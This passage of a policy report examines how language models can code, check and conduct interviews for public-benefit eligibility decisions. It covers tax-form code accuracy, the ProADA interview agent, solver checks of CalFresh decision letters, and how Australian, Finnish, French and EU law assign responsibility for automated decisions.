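5. The finished program faces a separate set of returns, written by accountants, that played no part in the repairs.

Han and colleagues compared this with letting the model calculate the tax itself, with writing the program once and leaving it alone, and with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the whole program after seeing test results. These are the shares of returns for 2025 that were entirely correct:

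| Model | Calculates directly, with web search | Program, first draft | Program after ordinary debugging | Program after cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Opus's first draft of the program did worse than its direct answers, but testing made the program much better. Repairs can also introduce errors. On the forms for 2024, GPT-6's first draft was right on every return, and ordinary debugging reduced its accuracy to 86%. An agency therefore has to repeat its tests after each revision, using cases the model has not seen.

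Code with a perfect score can still contain wrong rules. The accountants' returns exercised only about 73% of the code's branches (the paths a program can take at a condition), and the rest tend to apply to rare households. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 cells and compared Opus's code with a human-written reference by formal proof, which covers all possible inputs. The two versions were equivalent in 43 cells. Six of the seven differences came from errors in Opus's code and one from an error in the reference, which used 400,000 dollars for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the 200,000 in the instructions.

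Tax forms are also an easy kind of law to code, because the tax service has already broken the statute into numbered lines and settled most questions of interpretation in its instructions. No such form exists for a new phrase like "each child living with the applicant".

Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells software of this type, argue that drafting rules in advance lets experts review the uncertain step before any claims are decided. A model that decides claims directly can make a mistake on any claim, while a written rule stays the same until somebody changes it. Their software gave the expected answer in all 225 of their test scenarios. This is weak evidence because they derived the expected answers from formal rules of the same kind, but their argument is sound if experts do review the rules. They are trying the software in a British immigration pilot in which solicitors make the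 decisions.

### The model interviews the claimant

A correct program still needs facts, and claimants rarely supply them in the form it requires. Toles and colleagues, who created the BeNYfits test of benefit interviews, built an agent called ProADA to address this problem. Before any conversation starts, GPT-4o turns each benefit's eligibility rules into a short program. The program then runs with an empty record of the claimant.

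It stops at the first fact it needs and cannot find. Normally that would be a crash, but ProADA uses it to choose the next question. It passes the name of the missing entry to a language model, together with the rules and the conversation so far. The model writes a question, converts the reply into a number or one of a fixed list of options, and stores it. The program then starts again from the top and runs until it reaches another gap or a result. For Mara, the exchange might leave this record:

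```
Missing entry       Mara's reply                      Stored
lives in city       "Yes, since 2019"                 yes
household size      "Me and my two kids"              3
household income    "2,250 in March"                  2,250
in care home        "No, we're all at home"           no

Result: YES
```

If Mara had lived outside the city, the program would have refused her at rule 1 without requesting her income. The British Nationality Act program chose its questions in much the same way, but ProADA also accepts answers in ordinary sentences.

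Toles and colleagues told GPT-4o not to put default values in the code, so a missing fact leads to a question instead of counting as "false" or zero. This removes one of the most common ways rule-based systems have harmed people with incomplete records.

ProADA's average F1 score was 55.6, compared with 42.2 for the best model under plain prompting. It also needed fewer questions, 16.5 per conversation instead of 23.7. But the average combines two very different sets of households:

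| | 25 typical households | 56 households chosen to cover unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| ProADA with GPT-4o | 60.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before each step | 20.9 | 50.4 |
| Best result under plain prompting | 45.0 | 58.3 |

All of ProADA's advantage came from the typical households. On the unusual ones, it did no better than the same model reasoning in plain text, and it found only 39% of the benefits those households qualified for. This is probably because a program keeps an interview in order but cannot cover an exception that its author left out. The sets of households are small, and Toles and colleagues ran the GPT-4o tests only once, so the exact figures may not hold. A newer model would also write better programs.

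ProADA sometimes mixed up members of a household, though less often when the claimant gave their names. It also could not continue if the claimant replied "I don't know". A benefit office would have to add a third outcome, in which the program refers the case to an official.

Separating these steps also helps protect privacy, which matters because eligibility can depend on facts such as domestic violence or HIV status. Only the program-writing step needs a powerful outside model, and that step involves no personal data. ProADA still scored 46.2 when the interviews were conducted by a much smaller model that an agency could run itself.

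Because the facts are stored, Mara can also dispute them. Suppose she writes that her eldest "moved back in February", and the model stores a household of two. The program then applies the wrong limit and refuses her. Testing the program would not reveal the error, because the program handles a household of two correctly. Mara can correct the number in a minute if the city shows her the stored facts before it decides, but if she sees only the result, she is in the same position as Grace with her 650 pounds.

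### A solver checks the letter

The third arrangement examines the reasons for a decision, not the decision itself. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They used a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together.

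They first had OpenAI's o1 model translate the state's CalFresh regulations into logical rules, one provision at a time, using a fixed vocabulary of terms such as "gross income". Each rule kept the number of its provision. They then took 50 contested decisions from the state's public register of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each decision, o1 translated the reason in the county's letter into the same vocabulary, and other software extracted the facts from the hearing record. The solver then checked the rules, the facts and the letter's claims together for a contradiction.

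One case concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone. He earned 728.11 dollars a month in a shop and received 1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of 2,678.41. The county ended his food assistance because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one, which the study gives as 2,082 dollars. Simplified, the check looks like this:

```
Rule 63-409.111   if income > limit, then not eligible
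Facts             income = 2,678.41     limit = 2,082

Letter says "not eligible"     no contradiction
Letter says "eligible"         contradiction with rule 63-409.111
```

For the second result, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reversed the outcome of all 50 decisions and left the reasons unchanged. Together with the originals, this gave them 50 letters that should pass and 50 that should fail. The solver classified about 98% correctly. It made no mistakes in four of the five subject areas and was right 90% of the time on student status.

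When the solver finds a contradiction, it also lists a small set of provisions that, taken together, contradict the letter. This worked less well, with F1 scores for identifying the right provision ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. A solver that always listed the right provision along with two wrong ones would score 0.5. Such a list could still save an appeal lawyer time, but the lawyer would have to read all three provisions.

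Reversed outcomes are an easy test, because no county would write that somebody qualifies because their income is too high. Software could catch this just by checking for the words "exceeds the limit" next to "eligible". The errors in real letters are less obvious, such as using last year's limit, overlooking an exemption or counting a person who has moved out. Each test case also depended on a single provision, whereas many real decisions depend on several. A harder test would use letters that a judge had found defective at a hearing.

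The check is also lenient because it looks only for contradictions. If the coded rules never mention facilities, a letter with an invented ground like Colorado's "not in an approved facility" could pass. An agency can make the check stricter by leaving out the letter's reasoning and entering the opposite outcome. If that outcome is consistent with the rules and facts, they did not require the refusal.

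A mistranslated rule can also cause false alarms. Under the CalFresh regulations, a student must meet at least one exemption to be eligible. In the version that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla publish, the coded rule states that every student has an exemption and does not mention eligibility. For a student without an exemption, that rule contradicts the facts whatever the county decides, so the solver would reject even a correct refusal. A lawyer could spot this error by comparing the one line of code with the provision.

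### A valid letter and a correct decision

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla claim only that the solver tests the explanation. A letter can fail even though the decision was right, for instance if the county cites the income rule when the applicant was actually ineligible because of residency. It can also pass even if the decision was wrong.

In the San Diego case, the hearing record mentions two income limits for a single person, 1,354 dollars normally and 2,082 dollars for people with a special status. The man's income was over both. But the county could send exactly the same sentence to someone with an income of 1,700 dollars, and whether it was true would depend on whether that person had the special status, which the letter did not mention.

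The man also testified that he had been told his unemployment benefit would not count as income. Under the regulations it did count, and the county won. The letter that passed the solver's check included neither his income nor the limit, and its stated reason did not explain why he was over the limit. A letter can thus be consistent with the law and still be nearly useless to the person receiving it. The solver had all the missing figures, so the county could have printed them.

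### Wrong facts, disputed readings and unlawful rules

The solver also took the man's income as given. At the hearing he said his unemployment benefit might soon end. If it had already ended and the county had not yet updated its records, his income would have been 728.11 dollars, below both limits, and the letter would still have passed the solver's check. Generated code has the same weakness, and so does an interview if the claimant makes a mistake or the model stores the wrong value. Only evidence from outside the system, such as a payslip or a birth certificate, can correct a wrong fact.

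Disputed readings are a different problem because there may be no correct answer to test against. To expose them, Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models each encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for combinations of facts on which two encodings gave different results. A language model turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

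One story concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to police forces. The EU's AI Act bans such systems but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four encodings banned the system and four allowed it, depending on whether they applied the exception to all police use or only to data that the police acquired lawfully. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause.

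The method, applied to "each child living with the applicant", could produce a case like Leo's before any separated parents claimed the grant. The council could then choose between the address and the nights while it was still drafting the rule. But the solver cannot determine which reading is right, and it finds no conflicting cases if all the models encode the same reading. Vernie and Grabmair give an example from consumer law in which two models shared an error, so comparing their encodings could not reveal it. If nine models all encoded the registered address, that reading would look more settled than it is.

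An unlawful rule can go undetected in all three arrangements. Suppose Robodebt's designers had used them. A model given the policy would have coded the income averaging correctly, and tests written from the same policy would have confirmed it. An interviewing model would have accurately recorded that Nina earned 13,000 dollars in the year. A solver using rules taken from the policy would have confirmed that the letter demanding 2,600 dollars from her was consistent with those rules.

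The solver would have stopped Nina's letter only if its rules came from the statute and so required a figure for each fortnight. The CalFresh study used the state's regulations, which restate federal law, so the solver would not catch a mistake in that restatement. Even if the solver had applied the right statute, Australian officials could have overruled it as easily as they disregarded their own lawyers.

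## Who answers in law for an automated decision

If the city's system wrongly refuses Mara's heating grant, a court needs an official or a public body to hold responsible, because she cannot sue the software. The court may first have to decide whether the system's output counts as a decision. Most of the law on who is responsible and what counts as a decision dates from when government software was rule-based.

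### Treating the output as an official's decision

Many Australian statutes use a legal fiction to make a named person responsible for automated decisions. Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 acts that authorise automated decisions. Only some of them add safeguards.

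The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a guide for agencies that want new legislation drafted, says that an automated system may make an administrative decision only if an act expressly allows it. The act must also specify the position of the person who is ultimately responsible. This is usually the minister or agency head, who will not have seen the file.

The legal fiction gives Mara a defendant and someone who must give her reasons for the decision, but she can't learn from it who chose the rule or who failed to test it. In the case of Robodebt, it took a royal commission to find that out.

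Estonia's Supreme Court reached a similar position in 2023 without such a statute. The Environment Agency's system had granted tree-felling permits automatically, without first informing the public as the law required. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024), the court held that the authority running a system is responsible for the lawfulness of the system's decisions. It must ensure that the data are accurate, complete and up to date, and that the system meets every legal standard. If the technology can't do this, a person must step in. On this reasoning, an agency could not excuse a wrongful refusal by pointing out that language models are unpredictable.

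### The letter nobody read

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. On 8 December, the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that he still owed the rest of the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it.

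The official handling the case had typed some details into a template, and software had produced and sent the letter. He had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive such a large sum, and he had not yet considered the request.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already used up the power to waive the interest, so the later, less generous decision was invalid, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The Federal Court of Australia rejected his argument by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an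 outward act expressing it, and that the letter was not a decision because nobody had reached a conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an agency should not be able to disown something that looks like a decision, comes from an authorised official and gives the recipient no reason for doubt. He added that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static" when machines make more and more of the decisions. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mismatch was "unlikely to arise very often", which Kerr doubted. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018.

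Language models make Kerr's doubt more persuasive. Suppose an official approves Mara's grant for March and has a model write the letter, which says the city has approved the grant "for the winter". If the official sends the letter unread and Mara plans her spending around it, she is in Pintarich's position. With a template, somebody can at least check the fixed sentences once, but a model may write new ones in every letter.

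A provision like section 6A may not help her. It covers decisions that a program makes under an authorised arrangement, but here a person was supposed to decide and the software only drafted the wording. Agencies now use language models mostly for this kind of drafting.

The majority accepted that its test may not suit every legal question. The court also did not let Pintarich argue at that late stage that the letter was a binding contract or a promise he could rely on, so someone in his position might still win on one of those grounds.

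### Finland: rules set in advance

Finland decides by the kind of system whether software may act alone. Parliament approved general rules on 23 February 2023, and they took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for agencies to adapt existing systems, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act defines an automated decision as one that closes a case without a person reviewing and approving it. Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, a page on Finland's public employment website, sets out the conditions:

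1. The case must need no individual judgement, or an official must already have made the judgements it needs.
2. The system must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law.

The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that the authority must also tell people when software has decided their case, and that they can request an administrative review of a refusal.

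A Finnish city could therefore let a program decide Mara's claim if every fact came from a register. If the claim required a judgment about whether her eldest child still lived with her, an official would make it and the program could do the rest. A language model could not decide the claim alone, because no rule set in advance determines how it will read her letter.

Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher writing when the reform was still a bill, notes that it covers only decisions that are both rule-based and fully automated. The Finnish registration office PRH distinguishes these from cases in which its system prepares a draft and an officer checks and finalises it. A tool like Nevada's, which writes a decision for a referee to sign, would presumably belong to the second group and fall outside section 53e, even if the referee rarely changed a word.

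### France: an algorithm the agency can explain

In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Opponents argued that officials would give up their duty to consider each person's situation, and that nobody could know which rules a self-learning algorithm was applying. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, upheld the law that June because it came with safeguards:

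- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request.
- If the agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis of a decision.
- People can appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.
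- The agency must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it handled their case.

The Council concluded from the last safeguard that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

A supplier could correctly reply that this does not describe a language model, whose weights stay fixed until the supplier releases a new version. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model handled Mara's claim. The Assemblée nationale amendment that proposed this requirement had the stated aim of keeping officials from relying on algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, and it gave deep learning as an example. Language models are built with deep learning, so a French agency probably cannot let one decide alone.

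The ban on sensitive data is the broader obstacle, because it applies to rule-based programs too. France could not let an algorithm alone decide Joan's aged care level, because that level depends on her health. Even the heating grant might be a problem, because a record that somebody lives in a care home can reveal something about their health.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for certain systems, but only if they count as AI. Under the Act, that depends on whether a system *infers* from its input how to produce an output. According to the preamble, the definition excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging, but it would cover a language model doing the same job.

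The AI Act's preamble also counts as AI some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The British Nationality Act program, which worked backwards through a chain of rules, might therefore qualify, even though people wrote all the rules. The AI Act could then cover that program, a harmless research prototype, but not Robodebt.

The Act classifies systems within its definition as "high-risk" if authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Agencies must assign competent staff to that oversight, keep logs and inform the people affected.

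An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work, but it never applies to systems that profile people. A supplier might use it for a tool that summarises benefit files, but would find it harder to use for one that recommends a refusal.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Mara could learn that a model had recommended the refusal and that the reason was her income, but not necessarily why the model had overlooked a child. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

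An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so benefits claimants probably can't use it before 2 December 2027 either.

### When a score is already a decision

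Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The restriction applies whether the software performs a simple calculation or uses a language model. An agency may make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights.

The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and maintained that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender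 didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to explain it.

The argument in SCHUFA also applies to a benefit office where officials approve nearly every draft a language model writes. The number of drafts they change would then be legal evidence as well as a measure of quality. But SCHUFA concerned a credit score, while a draft gives reasons that an official can weigh, so a court would have to extend the ruling to treat the draft as the decision.

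Here is how these laws would treat three ways of deciding Mara's claim. The EU rules apply in Finland and France too.

| | Rule-based program decides alone | Language model decides alone | Language model drafts, official signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish section 53e | Allowed if no individual judgement remains | Not allowed | Outside the rules |
| French limits on algorithms as sole basis | Allowed, with safeguards | Probably not allowed | Outside the limits if the official really decides |
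| High-risk duties in the AI Act | Probably exempt | Covered from December 2027 | Probably covered from December 2027 |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Covered | Covered | Covered if the official draws strongly on the draft |

### Australia: what is law and what is proposed

Australia has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission reported. The commission recommended only that the government "should consider" a consistent legal framework covering review, explanations and published rules (recommendation 17.1) and "consider" a body for monitoring and audit (recommendation 17.2), so a government can accept both recommendations without passing a law.

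*Automated decision-making reform*, by the Attorney-General's Department, reports that the department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and received 41 submissions. People wanted to know when agencies use automation, get clear explanations and have a person who can correct mistakes. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework. The department had been working on one since at least 2024, so the announcement meant that existing work would continue.

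On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk systems and give those affected a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Chaney argues that the lack of a general law meant the aged care tool's override problem needed a separate political fight. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that organisations for older and disabled people also called for safeguards. The Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own bill.

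| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate acts that authorise automated decisions | Law |
| Duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies | Law, from 10 December 2026 |
| Drafting guidance of March 2026 | Advice to agencies, not law |
| Right to request an explanation of an automated decision | Government has agreed to introduce it |
| General framework | In preparation |
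| Body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Under consideration |
| Chaney's bill | Proposed, with little prospect of government support |

The privacy duty is the only new general rule. It covers computer programs that use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this can include ordinary software and systems that assist a person who makes the final decision. Australia has therefore avoided the EU's problem of definition. But a privacy policy describes only kinds of decisions, so Nina could read that Centrelink uses software to calculate debts without learning how it calculated hers. In its guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) describes notifying each person individually only as "good practice".

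Even general disclosure would be an improvement. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published its policies on doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Meanwhile, the government has proposed wider powers to automate. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion. According to iTnews, Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that this would automate judgements people normally make, without adequate protection against unlawful decisions. The March drafting guidance is more cautious, requiring agencies to get advice before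 they propose to automate a discretion and warning that a system may fetter it.

The bill addresses the question of authority that kept Joan's delegate from changing her level, but it would give the authority to the software. If Parliament gives a computer system a discretion, a claimant can no longer argue that only a person could lawfully exercise it. She could still argue that the system had left out something relevant to her case, but she would have to find out what it had taken into account.

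### What a supplier has to explain

Suppose the city rents a language model from a technology company and uses it to decide heating grants. Mara's legal claim is against the city. The city may have a claim against the company under their contract, but Mara is not a party to that contract and may never see it.

The city and the company also each hold only part of the information needed to explain why she was refused. The city has her letter, the prompt and the answer, while the company knows how it trained and tested the model. Neither can trace how the model's billions of weights produced the answer, so the city cannot get a complete explanation even if it pays for one.

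The city can buy the means to test the model. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 2025, about a customer who was refused a phone contract, the Court of Justice suggested that an agency or company might explain an automated decision by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. The city could do this by rerunning Mara's claim with a different household size, so the contract should ensure that the model version used to refuse her claim stays available until the time for appeals has passed. It should also let the city give the prompts, logs and test results to claimants, their experts and the courts.

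Suppliers may object that this reveals trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the credit-checking company invoked a national law that generally barred access to information if releasing it would endanger a business secret. The court rejected this blanket exclusion. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

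French law puts more pressure on the agency by barring it from basing a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings must stay secret. This gives an agency that wants to automate a reason, before it signs a contract, to reject suppliers that won't disclose how their systems work. In Spain, Civio had to fight for seven years to get access to BOSCO's code.

Australia may choose a weaker rule. In a 2024 paper, the Attorney-General's Department suggested that agencies could be exempt from transparency duties and other safeguards if disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Participants in the consultation wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security or protecting people from harm. Their view is better for decisions about benefits, given the trouble that secrecy caused in Idaho, and a confidentiality order can still protect a supplier's trade secrets.

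Under the AI Act, a customer can also become a provider. If the city adapts a general-purpose chatbot to decide benefits, it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on a provider's duties, including documentation and testing. The model's developer must give companies and agencies that build on it some technical information, but may protect its trade secrets. It is reasonable to put responsibility on the body that chose the use, but a small city can't fulfil these duties without the developer's cooperation, so it has to negotiate that cooperation in the contract.

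### Regulating the technique or the effect

Finland's approach has a practical advantage because officials can usually tell whether they have written down the rules a system applies, and a lawyer can check those rules before the first claim arrives. A law that treated all software alike might require every agency to publish its decision rules. The Attorney-General's Department recognised in its paper that an agency using a language model could not do this.

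The fact that people wrote a system's rules is weak evidence that the system is safe. People wrote Robodebt's formula, the 900 wrong rules in Colorado and the all-or-nothing repayment rule in the Netherlands. Finnish law requires processing rules to follow from the applicable law, so Robodebt's income averaging would have been unlawful there. But the practice was also unlawful in Australia, where it continued for four years.

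The boundary is also hard to draw. Australia's aged care algorithm is only partly rule-based, so people could disagree about which category it belongs in. If GPT-6 drafts the code for the heating grant and a lawyer approves it, the finished program runs like any other rule-based system. But the AI Act's exclusion requires that people alone define the rules, and it is unclear whether they have done so here.

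A person's need for protection does not depend on whether a formula or a language model produced the decision. Suppose a formula assigns Nina a false debt of 2,600 dollars and a language model assigns her neighbour the same debt. To contest it, both have to find old payslips and persuade the same agency. Under the AI Act, only the neighbour would have a right to an explanation. Nina would have to rely on data protection law, which might not help her if an official had made the decision after a real review of the formula's result.

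Laws based on a decision's effect avoid this problem but have drawbacks. Phrases such as "significantly affects" are vague, and thousands of simple calculators could become subject to useless paperwork. Most automation in the Australian government is this simple. A threshold based on the size of the loss, and on whether the person depends on the payment, would exclude much of it without exempting a scheme like Robodebt.

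An agency's duties to give notice and reasons, to offer a review by someone who can change the result, and to name an official who answers for it should depend on how the decision affects the person. How the agency has to prove that its system works can depend on the technique. For Nina's debt, it would have to publish the formula and compare it with the statute. For her neighbour's, it would need stored prompts, a fixed version of the model, and error rates from checked cases.
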